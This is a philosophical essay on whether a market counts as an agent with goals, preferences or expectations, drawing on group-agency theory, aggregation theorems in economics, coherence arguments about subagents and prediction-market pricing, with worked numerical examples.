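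We can explain the queues, the poor grain and the bribes together by saying that people who can't get what they want at the legal price will try other means. This unifies them just as well as saying that the market wants to clear, and it predicts more, such as that retired people will do the queueing and restaurants the bribing. So the episodes meet Bennett's condition, but the beliefs and desires that unify them are the traders'. The pushback against the cap shows that the traders have many separate goals, which the cap has left in place. A goal of the market's own would be easier to detect where it conflicted with the traders' goals. Suppose the merchants form a cartel and hold back grain. Any resistance will come from a merchant who profits by undercutting the others or a buyer who wants cheaper bread, and if nobody is in a position to gain by breaking the cartel, the shortage will continue.

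### A boundary and norms of its own

In any case, Barandiaran and colleagues would not accept successful prediction as enough to make a system an agent. They asked how a system has to work to be an agent regardless of how anyone describes it. They started from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment, and drew three conditions from it.

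The first condition, which Barandiaran and colleagues called individuality, is that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because that grouping is useful to somebody. A living cell builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water around it. Barandiaran and colleagues argued that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, being an agent, would need another observer, and so on. The regress seems to show that some agents must draw their own boundaries, but it doesn't obviously show that all of them must.

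A market's boundary is more objective than the workplace's. If it costs €2 to carry a sack of wheat between two towns, their wheat prices can't stay more than about €2 apart for long, because carters will buy in one and sell in the other. Whether the towns belong to one market is therefore a fact about the trade between them, and an economist who draws the line elsewhere is mistaken. But a cell has to maintain its membrane to survive, whereas no one's trading keeps the market's boundary in place. If a railway cuts the cost of carriage to 50 cents, the market spreads along the line, and the carters and merchants have no reason as traders to prevent it.

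The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be a source of activity and not merely undergo what happens to it. Barandiaran and colleagues found this hard to state exactly. Defining the source as whatever supplies the energy works for a swimming bacterium, but it is hard to apply to a gliding bird, which steers with tiny movements while the wind supplies the energy. They also considered statistical measures of whether changes inside a system come before changes outside it, but doubted that these could be enough. It also isn't enough for a movement to start inside the body, because an agent has to act as a whole. A patient with Parkinson's disease doesn't perform her tremors, because they come from a part of her that is malfunctioning.

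High wheat prices lead farmers to plough up pasture, so a market certainly changes its surroundings. It is less clear that the market does so as a whole, because individual people make every bid and plough every field. But each person responds to a price that everyone else's bids helped to set, so this isn't much like a tremor either. I don't think the condition gives a definite answer for markets.

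The third condition is normativity. The system must regulate what it does by norms that come from its own organisation, so that things can go well or badly for it regardless of what an observer wants. A bacterium helps keep itself alive by swimming towards glucose. A candle flame also sustains itself, by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing to keep burning when the wax runs low. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, uses this contrast to explain why self-maintenance alone is not enough. She reports Di Paolo's view that an agent must also be able to improve its situation when conditions turn against it.

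A market looks more like the flame. Sellers go where the buyers are, so trade attracts more trade. When buyers leave, sellers leave too, so a decline tends to lead to further decline. A town council may cut stall fees to save its wheat market, but then the council has the goal and the market benefits from it. A market falls short because its members mostly do nothing to keep it going, whatever they do to keep themselves going. Not being alive doesn't rule a market out, since Tomczyk argues that some groups can meet all three conditions although only their members are living things.

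### Why a court cannot simply count votes

List and Pettit also think that some groups pass, and their reason has to do with consistency. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if the contract was valid and he did what it forbade, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he do what it forbade? | Is he liable? |
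|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a group's majority judgments are inconsistent even though each member's judgments are consistent. For example, a court of three judges may hold, by two to one on each question, that a contract was valid, that the defendant did what the contract forbade, and that he isn't liable.

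Counting the votes differently won't remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule can do all four of these things: handle any consistent opinions the judges may hold, give every judge equal weight, apply the same standard to every proposition, and always produce complete and consistent answers. The proof is short for these three judges. Each of three claims has two supporters: "the contract was valid", "he did what it forbade", and "those two claims are not both true". A rule that gives judges equal weight and treats propositions alike must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the court still contradicts itself, because it must accept their opposites: that the contract was not valid, that he didn't do what it forbade, and that the contract was valid and he did what it forbade.

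So a court that has to be consistent can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, but this makes the defendant liable although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or it can vote on liability alone and leave its reasons unstated, but then a later court will have difficulty working out what the case decided. Now suppose there is a third premise, that the claimant sued in time, and each judge rejects a different premise. Each premise still has a majority of two to one, so a court that votes on the premises holds the defendant liable although every judge thinks he isn't.

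List and Pettit conclude that if a group has to act consistently on connected questions, its attitudes on them can't be fully determined by its members' attitudes on those same questions. On their account, the members still produce the group's attitudes, for example by taking a vote, checking the result against what the group has already decided, and revising one or the other if they clash.

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that looking closely at the members undermines this conclusion. Judge B thinks the defendant isn't liable, but can see that sincere votes on the premises would lead to a finding of liability. If she votes against the validity of the contract, despite believing it valid, that premise fails by two to one and the court finds the defendant not liable. To predict what the court will do, we need to know what the judges want and how they expect one another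 to vote. Moen concludes that group agency can be a useful fiction, but that the real agents are individuals.

The objection shows that the court's judgment needn't be independent of what its members want, but it seems less damaging to the claim that the court has a judgment. Judge B votes insincerely because the court will act on its answers to the premises, and later courts may treat those answers as settled. Her strategy makes sense only if the procedure produces a result that counts as the court's. Moen could reply that this fact, too, consists of individuals' expectations about one another. The dispute would then be partly about how much an individual-level explanation may include.

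A market doesn't face the judges' problem in the same form. When a baker buys a sack at €25 and his neighbour buys one at €24, neither trade commits the market to anything. But markets do remove some inconsistencies. Carters who buy wheat in the town where it is cheap and sell it in the town where it is expensive bring the two prices into line, though no one has compared the prices on the market's behalf. If consistency is a sign of agency, someone who thinks markets are agents could cite this as evidence.

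### Pettit's argument against the market

Pettit answers that defender in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) by distinguishing two kinds of evidence that something is an agent. One is how it deals with its impersonal surroundings, which we can observe in a fox. The other is how it deals with others, as when someone makes a promise and keeps it. Both kinds may help us with a human being, but Pettit argued that with a group, only its dealings with others can in practice settle whether it is an agent.

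The argument depends on robustness, the persistence of a goal-seeking pattern when circumstances or the members' own attitudes change. A single result is poor evidence of a goal because it could be luck. We also need reason to think the system would have reached the same result by another route if things had been different. When a fox keeps getting at the hens, we naturally attribute the goal to the fox. But a group's members have their own goals, which may already explain everything the group appears to do.

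Pettit thinks this is true of a market. It looks as if it seeks the clearing price given demand, and it continues to look that way through hail, good harvests and changes of diet. But the pattern lasts because buyers want to pay less and sellers want to earn more, and they would want this whether or not the market cleared. The carters close the gap between two towns for the same reason. If the traders stopped caring about gain, nothing would make them resume clearing the market. The pattern is only as robust as their independent wish to trade for gain, and that wish explains it without a further agent.

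He makes a similar point about traffic. When an ambulance comes up behind a line of cars, they pull aside and a gap opens. The traffic behaves as if it knew where the ambulance was and wanted to let it through, but the gap depends entirely on each driver hearing the siren and pulling over, out of concern for the patient or to avoid a fine.

Suppose the members' separate wishes don't explain a group's behaviour, because the members go on serving one goal when their own preferences change, including in situations nobody planned for. They can do this only if they have some way of telling what the group is aiming at and what it takes to be true. Pettit thinks that only commitment to a common voice could give them this. The members accept a vote, a committee or a spokesman as speaking for the group, and undertake to act in line with what is said in its name. This takes some work because, as the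 discursive dilemma shows, a voice put together from majority votes on each question would sooner or later contradict itself, and the members couldn't then act in line with everything it said.

If a group's members can act consistently with what is said in the group's name, the group can also speak to outsiders. It can sign a contract, answer a complaint or admit a fault, and others can hold it to what it has said. Pettit calls this capacity conversability. He concludes that we can recognise only conversable groups as agents, and that these groups are agents in their own right rather than fronts for their members.

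In a later article, Pettit (2023) divides group agency into purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. A farmers' cooperative that sells wheat could have all of these. It can switch to barley when wheat does badly, its members go along with the rules, and they let a board speak for them. The board keeps its decisions consistent, and the cooperative can promise a mill 500 sacks by Friday. The market in which it sells has at most purposive flexibility, and cannot, for example, promise anyone a price.

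### Does the argument hold?

Employees have private reasons too. A baker's assistant comes to work at four in the morning for the wages, and the bakery would stop making bread if it stopped paying its staff. By Pettit's reasoning about the market, the firm's behaviour would then be only as robust as its employees' wish for pay, and the firm would be no more an agent than the market is.

The two cases differ in what we need to explain people's actions. Suppose the firm's board decides to switch from white bread to rye. The assistant wants her wages as much as before, and she may think rye is a mistake, but she now bakes rye. Her wish for pay explains why she does what the firm decides, but we need the decision itself to explain why she bakes rye. When hail leads a baker to buy less wheat, we can explain his choice by the hail, the price and his own plans, without mentioning any decision made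 for the market. So Pettit can accept that self-interest keeps a group agent running, as long as the members have an interest in carrying out the group's decisions. The firm's robustness is limited because employees can quit, but a fox's pursuit of its goals has limits too.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that Pettit seems to tie the market's pattern too closely to the wish for gain. If charities that feed the poor replaced half the buyers, and monks raising money for a hospital replaced the merchants, the market would still clear at €25 as long as the newcomers were willing to buy and sell the same amounts at each price. Computer traders that bid at random can also come close to the clearing price if the rules stop them from trading at a loss. The pattern is therefore more robust than Pettit allows, and the rules and the traders' budgets help sustain it.

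This doesn't make the market an agent, since a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl whether the bowl is glass or steel, without having a goal. But it does weaken the second half of Pettit's argument, which assumes that if the members' wishes don't explain a group's pattern, only commitment to a common voice could. Rules and budgets could also explain it, and so could selection. Merchants who regularly buy at high prices and sell at low ones go out of business, so those who remain tend to do the opposite, whatever they believe they are doing. None of these causes involves a voice. If they can hold a group to a pattern, it seems possible in principle that they could hold one to a goal, and people who regard insect colonies as agents think this has already happened.

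Pettit's earlier work with List leaves some room for this. A later survey, also called *Group Agency*, notes that List and Pettit allow a group agent to arise without a joint intention in certain circumstances. That concession also helps with a puzzle that Townsend (2013) raised about Pettit's theory in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*. Pettit says a set of individuals becomes a group agent when it undertakes to reason collectively. But it seems that only an agent can undertake to do something, so the group would apparently have to be an agent already. If groups can drift into agency through habits that no one adopted for that purpose, they don't have to become agents all at once. That makes it harder to insist that every group agent owes its unity to a commitment.

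Pettit's argument has a further limit. As the title of his 2014 chapter indicates, it concerns how to tell whether a group is an agent, and a test for this may miss some agents. A fox can't make a promise, and neither can List and Pettit's robot, yet both can pursue goals in the light of what they register. Speech therefore can't be part of what agency is, unless the philosopher Donald Davidson is right. According to Tomczyk, Davidson held that an agent must have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these require a grasp of conceptual language. Someone who accepts this can easily extend Pettit's conclusion from how we recognize agency to what agency is, but must then deny that foxes are agents.

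Without Davidson's view, Pettit's argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a market's clearing gives us no reason to believe in an agent besides the traders. That conclusion still matters, because clearing is the evidence people usually have in mind when they talk about what the market wants. Other evidence could count even if nobody spoke for the market. If merchants kept selling wheat at a loss whenever a shortage threatened, though none of them cared about the shortage and no rule or employer made them do it, we could reasonably ask whether they were serving the goal of some other agent.

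## Does a market behave as if it had one set of preferences?

The traders' combined purchases might reveal an agent besides the traders, even if the market's clearing does not. We often work out what a person wants from what she buys, and the traders in a market together buy certain totals at each set of prices. Economists have asked whether one rational person could have chosen those totals, and they call this imagined person a representative agent. If a market had one, talk of what the market wants would at least have a definite meaning.

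"Rational" here means only that a person ranks all the bundles of goods she might own and buys the highest-ranked one she can afford. A utility function records her ranking by giving higher numbers to bundles she likes better. We can look for signs of such a ranking in what she buys. If she buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she shouldn't later buy B when she could have afforded A. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference.

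### One shopper in place of two

Suppose a market has two traders, A and B. Whatever the prices, A spends three quarters of his income on apples and the rest on pears, while B spends a quarter on apples and the rest on pears. Together they own 100 apples and 100 pears. If each owns half of both, they have equal incomes and half of all spending goes on apples, so an apple trades for one pear. If A instead owns 90 of each fruit, he has 90% of the income, and apples' share of spending is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. An apple then trades for 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 pears.

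| | A has 50% of income | A has 90% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on apples | 50% | 70% |
| Price of an apple, in pears | 1 | 2.33 |
| A ends up with | 75 apples, 25 pears | 96.4 apples, 75 pears |
| B ends up with | 25 apples, 75 pears | 3.6 apples, 25 pears |

The total holdings and the two traders' tastes are the same in both cases. But if an outside merchant offered apples at two pears each, nobody would buy in the first case, and both traders would in the second. So we can't say whether this market prefers an apple to two pears until we know who owns what.

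In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out what it would take for the distribution of income never to matter. If we move a euro from A to B, total purchases stay the same only if B spends it exactly as A would have done. Each person's demand for a good must therefore have the form

*Dᵢ*(*p*, *yᵢ*) = *αᵢ*(*p*) + *β*(*p*) *yᵢ*

where *p* stands for the prices and *yᵢ* for the person's income. The amount *αᵢ* can differ from person to person, but *β*, the extra quantity that someone buys with an extra euro, must be the same for everyone. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) state the condition in terms of Engel curves, which plot a person's purchases against income. Total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope.

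A's and B's Engel curves are straight but have different slopes, so moving a euro from A to B cuts total spending on apples by 50 cents. Real shoppers surely differ at least as much. Under Gorman's condition, a vegetarian would have to spend as much of an extra €100 on meat as a meat-eater would.

### What survives when demands are added up

Gorman's condition has to hold for every distribution of income. We could weaken this requirement by fixing who owns what and looking only at how total demand responds to prices. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even then, total demand keeps almost none of the structure of one person's demand. Economists had long asked which demand functions could come from a single rational consumer, and *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) argues that the three were asking the same question about a whole market.

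Their results concern excess demand, which is what people want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that over some range of prices, the excess demand for a particular good can follow any polynomial at all. Debreu's version is more general. As Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, states it, we can take any function *Z* of the prices that meets three conditions:

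- *Z* is continuous, so it doesn't jump when prices change slightly.
- *p* · *Z*(*p*) = 0, which means that people offer goods worth exactly as much as the goods they want to buy (Walras' law).
- *Z*(*λp*) = *Z*(*p*) for any positive *λ*, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Some group of ordinary rational consumers will then have excess demands that add up to *Z* at all prices above a minimum, which we can set as low as we like. *Individual Excess Demands*, by Chiappori and Ekeland, gives a short proof that needs only as many consumers as goods.

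With two goods it isn't hard to see why. Suppose a grower has 100 apples, cares only for pears, and sells all her apples at any price. A buyer has 700 pears and no apples, and behaves like this:

| Price of an apple, in pears | Buyer wants | Grower sells | Excess demand for apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 105 | 100 | +5 |
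| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 90 | 100 | −10 |

When the price of apples is between 3 and 5 pears, the buyer wants more apples as the price rises. Perhaps he has fewer pears left and fills up on apples. This is odd but consistent. Whenever the price rises, he can no longer afford what he bought before, though he could have afforded his new purchase at the old price. His choices therefore show only that he is better off when apples are cheaper. This holds whatever quantities he buys, so we can choose them to make the total follow almost any curve.

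Together, however, the two contradict themselves in a way no rational person would. At 3 pears an apple, they want to give an outsider 10 apples for 30 pears. At 4 pears an apple, they would rather keep those 10 apples than trade them for 40 pears.

This market also clears at three prices, 2, 4 and 6 pears. If a shortage raises the price and a surplus lowers it, a price that starts at 3 will fall to 2, and one that starts at 5 will rise to 6. The price could stay at 4, but a small disturbance would move it toward 2 or 6. So someone who thinks a market's goal is to clear would still have to say at which price.

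The theorem is about what can happen, and the buyer in the example above is unusual. But Kirman reports a proof, by himself and Karl-Josef Koch, that a market of similar people need not behave any better. Even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income, excess demand can still take any form that the three conditions allow.

Variety in people's preferences seems to do more to make a market orderly. Kirman describes Jean-Michel Grandmont's result that a market has a single, stable equilibrium when people's preferences are spread out enough, even if individuals do nothing more rational than stay within their budgets. If so, orderly total demand isn't good evidence that either the market or its traders rank options rationally.

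Saari extended the theorem to every subset of two or more goods and presented it alongside a voting theorem with the same conclusion, that "anything can happen". Adding up purchases can produce the same kind of inconsistency as counting the votes of List and Pettit's judges.

### Kirman against the representative agent

Many economists continued to assume a representative agent. Kirman thought they did so because they wanted models that started from rational individuals and had one stable equilibrium. The theorem shows that rational individuals don't guarantee such an equilibrium, but treating the whole economy as one individual avoids the problem. Kirman called this approach "fundamentally erroneous" for several distinct reasons.

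A representative consumer who matches the economy today may not match it after a policy change. When A has 90% of the income, the market behaves like a person who spends 70% of her income on apples. An economist who used that person to predict the effects of a tax that evened out incomes would get the price of apples wrong, because after the tax the market would behave like a person who spends 50%.

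The representative can match total purchases both before and after the change and still prefer a situation that everyone in the market likes less. In 1984 Michael Jerison constructed an example with two people in which the representative prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, while both people prefer *b*. This couldn't happen if the traders together could have afforded *b*'s total when they chose *a*, because at least one of them could then have afforded their own part of *b* and passed it up. But a complete ranking also compares situations that were never on offer together, by linking such choices in a chain. One person's choice may account for one link and the other person's for the next, so neither has to share the resulting preference.

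Kirman seems right to conclude that economists shouldn't use the representative's preferences to judge whether a policy makes society better off. It is less clear that Jerison's example counts against the market being an agent. List and Pettit's court can also reach a verdict that every judge rejects, but people treat that verdict as the court's and act on it, whereas no trader does anything because the representative prefers *a*.

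Kirman also objected that a representative who fits the data may have to be a very unnatural person. For example, An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, modelled varied people who couldn't fully insure themselves and who could either work or not, but couldn't choose their hours. To explain the model's total employment, consumption and wages as one household's decisions, they had to give the household unstable tastes or a utility function of an implausible shape. They note that explaining aggregate American data often requires the same.

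More recently, Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, pointed out that most models don't need anything as strong as Gorman's condition. They asked whether a representative can at least have the same kind of preferences as the people she stands for. Their simplest example uses relative risk aversion, which measures how reluctant someone is to gamble a given proportion of what they have. Suppose two people share a reward, and one always has a risk aversion of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If we average their utilities with equal weights, the pair have a risk aversion of 0.5 when the reward is 1 unit but only about 0.24 when it is 100. The pair's risk aversion therefore changes with the size of the reward, even though each person's is constant. Jackson and Yariv also proved that when people consume separately, a representative of the same kind exists only if everyone's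 utility rises in a straight line with consumption, which economists almost never assume.

### A market that does maximise something

There are favourable cases, and the apples and pears are one of them if we hold incomes fixed. In a Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, buyers with fixed budgets compete for fixed supplies. Suppose that doubling everything in a person's basket always doubles that person's utility. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that the equilibrium then maximises a product of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets:

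*u*_A^(*b*_A) × *u*_B^(*b*_B)

Here *b*_A and *b*_B are the two buyers' shares of the total budget. For A we can use the utility *a*^(3/4) × *r*^(1/4), where *a* is his number of apples and *r* his number of pears, since someone with this utility spends three quarters of his income on apples. B's utility has the exponents swapped. If the two have equal budgets and halve the fruit, each has a utility of 50 and the weighted product is 50. In the market equilibrium each has a utility of about 57, so the product is also about 57, and no other division of the fruit gives a higher product.

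So this market maximises something, and with fixed budget shares it even has a representative agent. Dennett might well call that a real pattern, since we can predict total purchases at any price by treating the market as one person who spends 70% of her income on apples, without mentioning A or B. But the weights are the traders' budgets, so if A loses money to B, the market starts to maximise a different product. This makes it harder to understand than a person, whose aims don't usually change when money moves between her bank accounts.

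Besides, a system can maximise or minimise something without aiming to. A soap film stretched across a wire loop settles into the shape with the smallest area, but it has no aim. Similarly, A and B each try to get the fruit they like. Neither cares about the weighted product, and nothing in the market keeps track of it.

### Hard to exploit without a utility function

Some people have hoped to show in another way that a market has preferences. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, a penny to swap the pear for a plum, and a penny to swap the plum for an apple. After all three swaps she has an apple again but is threepence poorer, and the cycle can be repeated. According to several "coherence theorems", roughly, a system either acts as if it maximised a utility function or wastes resources in a similar way. Financial markets are notoriously hard to take money from, so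 one might infer that they have a utility function.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that this doesn't follow. Each trader in a market refuses any trade that would leave him worse off, so no series of trades can return all the traders to where they started except that someone has lost something. But which trades the market accepts depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which Wentworth calls a hidden state of the market. Two markets with the same total holdings can respond differently to the same offer, as A and B did to the merchant's apples.

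Wentworth compared this to a committee that orders pizza and has to agree unanimously on any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. If they have a mushroom pizza, they won't swap it for pepperoni, and vice versa. Their preferences are incomplete, which means that they neither rank one pizza above the other nor rank them equal. If they ranked them equal, they would accept a free swap in either direction. Wentworth argued that if there are finitely many options, any preferences without cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) can be represented by some committee of this kind.

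A commenter thought this argument depended entirely on the requirement of unanimity, and Wentworth agreed that it mostly did. That matters for the comparison, because traders don't really have a veto over what the market does. If a merchant brings in cheap apples, the local growers still have their own apples, but they get less for them and can't veto the merchant's sales. So the comparison works better for the goods traders hold than for the prices they can expect to get.

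Wentworth also wrote that economists already called the market's lack of a utility function "nonexistence of a representative agent". But another commenter had searched the economics literature and found no theorem general enough to establish Wentworth's claim. Gorman's result and the others concern particular kinds of representative agent. The informal argument that markets in general have no utility function seems to be Wentworth's own.

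### What the traders could agree to

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, raised two objections. One was that the hidden state appears only because we ask what the market prefers among total holdings. If we ask instead about complete lists of who gets what, "A gains an apple" and "B gains an apple" are different outcomes, and the market can reasonably treat them differently.

Wentworth answered that a market would still turn down good offers. For example, suppose an outsider offers two deals. In the first, A loses 1 apple and B gains 2 pears. In the second, A gains 3 apples and B loses 2 pears. A refuses the first deal and B refuses the second. Accepting both would have left A with 2 more apples and B with the same number of pears as before.

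Soares also objected that sensible traders wouldn't let this happen. They would accept both deals, A would give B an apple, and each would be an apple better off. He conceded that their utility functions alone don't determine how they should split the gain, so they also need a shared idea of what is fair.

This persuaded Wentworth, at least about traders as clever as Soares had in mind. With David Lorell he developed the point in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which uses another committee that has to agree on pizza. John and David give the toppings these utilities:

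| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, but their vetoes stop them from reaching it through anchovy. Suppose half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they will have anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

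If pepperoni were offered twice as often as anchovy, David would be giving up more than John. They could then toss a coin to decide whether David keeps his veto. Wentworth and Lorell argued that a system with gaps like this in its preferences will tend to make such contracts until the gaps are gone, and that it then has a utility function. They added that if real markets still have gaps, somebody could make money by arranging the contracts.

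They didn't claim to have a rigorous proof. Their argument assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely to come and how to share the gains, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that a committee that looked ahead while trading wouldn't need the contract. It could accept anchovy because it expected a later offer of pepperoni, without deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom. So it could avoid the loss and keep its incomplete preferences.

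Thornley's objection seems right, but the argument has another problem when applied to markets. In a large market, millions of traders, many of whom will never meet and some of whom aren't born yet, would have to reveal their tastes honestly and keep to the contract even when it went against them. Insurance and business partnerships achieve a little of this, but only for the people who sign. By signing, they bind themselves to a joint policy, which is close to what Pettit requires of a group agent. So even if the argument works, it shows only how some traders could turn themselves into an agent, not that the market already was one.

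A and B can also be hard to exploit and still miss gains from trade. Suppose that each has 50 apples and 50 pears and that they have never met. Each refuses trades that would make them worse off, so nobody can exploit them. But A would be just as happy with 65.8 apples and 21.9 pears, and B would be just as happy with 21.9 apples and 65.8 pears. A middleman could arrange this and keep about 12 apples and 12 pears, leaving neither A nor B worse off. Their original holdings were therefore not Pareto efficient, meaning that someone could have gained without anyone else losing.

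Once A and B have traded freely with each other, their holdings are Pareto efficient and the middleman has nothing left to take. But A still wants apples and B still wants pears, and trading has not given them a common goal. A fox, by contrast, can want a hen badly and still be easy to exploit, since a farmer may be able to lure it away from the henhouse with the same scrap of meat every night.

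## What does it mean to say that the market expects something?

An agent needs goals and some representation of its surroundings, and people readily speak as if markets had such a representation. On 18 November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published the minutes of its October meeting. RTTNews' *Fed Minutes Confirm Most Officials Expect Further Rate Hikes* (2026) reported a 94.7% chance of a quarter-point rise in interest rates in December, citing a tool from the exchange company CME Group. On the same day, Timiraos (2026) wrote in *Fed-Vertreter sahen bei Zinspause im Oktober künftig höhere Zinsen* that investors regarded the rise as almost certain. The headline "Markets expect a rate rise" could describe either report, although RTTNews' figure comes from prices and Timiraos's statement is about what people think.

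That headline could mean any of four things:

- Most traders believe that rates will rise. A poll of the traders would show whether this is true.
- The traders' probabilities have a high average. To find out, we would have to ask each trader for a number.
- Someone has worked out a high probability from a price. This takes only the price and a formula.
- The market is in a state that works as an expectation does, because past events have shaped it and it guides what the market does next. The evidence would be how the market responds to events, especially when the traders' own beliefs stay the same.

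The view of most traders, the average of their beliefs and the market price can easily differ. Suppose 100 people trade a contract that pays $1 if the central bank raises its rate. Sixty of them think the chance of a rise is 70%, and the other forty think it is 10%. Most of the traders think a rise more likely than not, but the average of their probabilities is only 46%. The price could be 46 cents, 60 cents or something else, depending on how they bet.

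### Getting a probability from a price

The simplest case is a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If it costs 60 cents, people usually say that the market puts the chance at 60%. The Rio Times' *Fed January Hike Odds Jump to 63.5%* (2026) reports the prices of two such contracts on the Fed's December meeting, from the American exchange Kalshi. The top of the Fed's target range was then 4%. The contract that paid out if the top ended up above 4% last traded at 98 cents, and the one that paid out if it ended up above 4.25% last traded at 5 cents. Read as probabilities, these prices give a 2% chance of no rise, a 93% chance of a quarter-point rise and a 5% chance of a larger one.

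Two days later, EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026) gave a 94.6% chance of a quarter-point rise and 5.4% of a half-point rise, and so 0% for no rise. Figures like these can come from the price of an interest-rate futures contract, which gives only an average. Here the average rise is 26.35 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A 5% chance of no rise, 84.6% of a quarter-point rise and 10.4% of a half-point rise would give the same average. Getting a single set of probabilities from it requires assuming that only two outcomes are possible.

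The result comes from bets and shouldn't be treated as a report of what people think. The Rio Times' *Fed January Hike Odds Fall to 47%* (2026) said a price on the betting site Polymarket showed "what traders believe today", though it also warned that one large order can move such a price. The newspaper's other description of these prices, "bets, not polls", is more accurate. On 2 December a Kalshi contract on the January meeting stood at 62 cents after a day in which people had traded about $270 worth of it, and most people with an opinion about January had presumably not traded it.

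### A market that learns when none of its traders does

In some markets, though, the price behaves much like the belief of one person who learns from experience. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) models traders who follow the Kelly rule, choosing the stakes that make their wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. For a yes-or-no event, they divide all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the probability they assign to each.

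Suppose A thinks an event has a probability of 0.8, B thinks 0.4, and each has €1 to bet. A puts 80 cents on the event and 20 cents against it, while B puts 40 cents on it and 60 cents against. Of the €2 in total, €1.20 is on the event, so the price is 0.6. A and B split the €2 in proportion to how much each bet on the outcome that occurs.

| | A's wealth | B's wealth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | €1.00 | €1.00 | 0.60 |
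| If the event occurs | €1.33 | €0.67 | 0.67 for the next such event |
| If it doesn't occur | €0.50 | €1.50 | 0.50 for the next such event |

(A could get the same result by keeping 50 cents and betting the other 50 on the event. In general, a Kelly trader whose probability *p* is above the price *m* bets a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of her wealth.)

With any number of traders, the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by their wealth:

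*m* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where *wᵢ* is each trader's share of the total wealth. If the event occurs, that share becomes *wᵢpᵢ*/*m*. So A's share rises from a half to 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or two thirds, and the next price for a like event is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.667.

This is also Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose someone who never bets is sure that either A's figure or B's is correct and thinks the two equally likely, so she gives the event a probability of 0.6. When the event occurs, she should, by Bayes' rule, raise her probability that A is correct to two thirds. Her probability for the next such event is then 0.667, the same as the market's.

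Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly traders who started with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs, and who never changed those beliefs. The traders bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was 0.5. The price closely followed the proportion of times the event had occurred so far, entirely because money moved from less accurate traders to more accurate ones. So the market learned from experience although none of its traders did, which Beygelzimer and colleagues described as an emergent "collective Bayesianity".

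They also proved a guarantee that holds for any series of events, even one chosen to make the market forecast badly. Each forecast receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The market's total penalty exceeds that of any trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the trader's initial share of the wealth. If the event in our example occurs in eight rounds out of ten, A's penalty is 5.00, B's is 8.35 and the market's is 5.66. Because A started with half the wealth, the market's penalty can never exceed A's by more than ln 2, or about 0.69. But the traders' opinions limit how accurate the market can become. If the event really happens nine times in ten, the price will rise towards A's 0.8 and stay there.

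This is good evidence for a state that works like an expectation, but that state is the distribution of wealth, not the price. If A and B had both believed 0.6, the price would still have been 0.6, but it would have stayed there whatever happened. Similarly, two people can both give a coin a 60% chance of landing heads when only one of them would change her mind after a few tosses.

However, a process can follow Bayes' rule without being anyone's belief. Suppose a field contains equal numbers of two strains of a weed. In a wet year, each plant of the first strain leaves eight seeds that grow and each plant of the second leaves four. In a dry year, they leave two and six. After one wet year, two thirds of the weeds belong to the first strain, just as two thirds of the money belonged to A. The mix of strains reflects the past weather and affects how the field will do next year, but few people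 would say the field expects rain. Anyone who thinks the Kelly market has expectations should either say the same about the field or explain what it lacks. One possible answer is that the traders use the price to decide how much to bet, whereas no plant uses the mix of strains.

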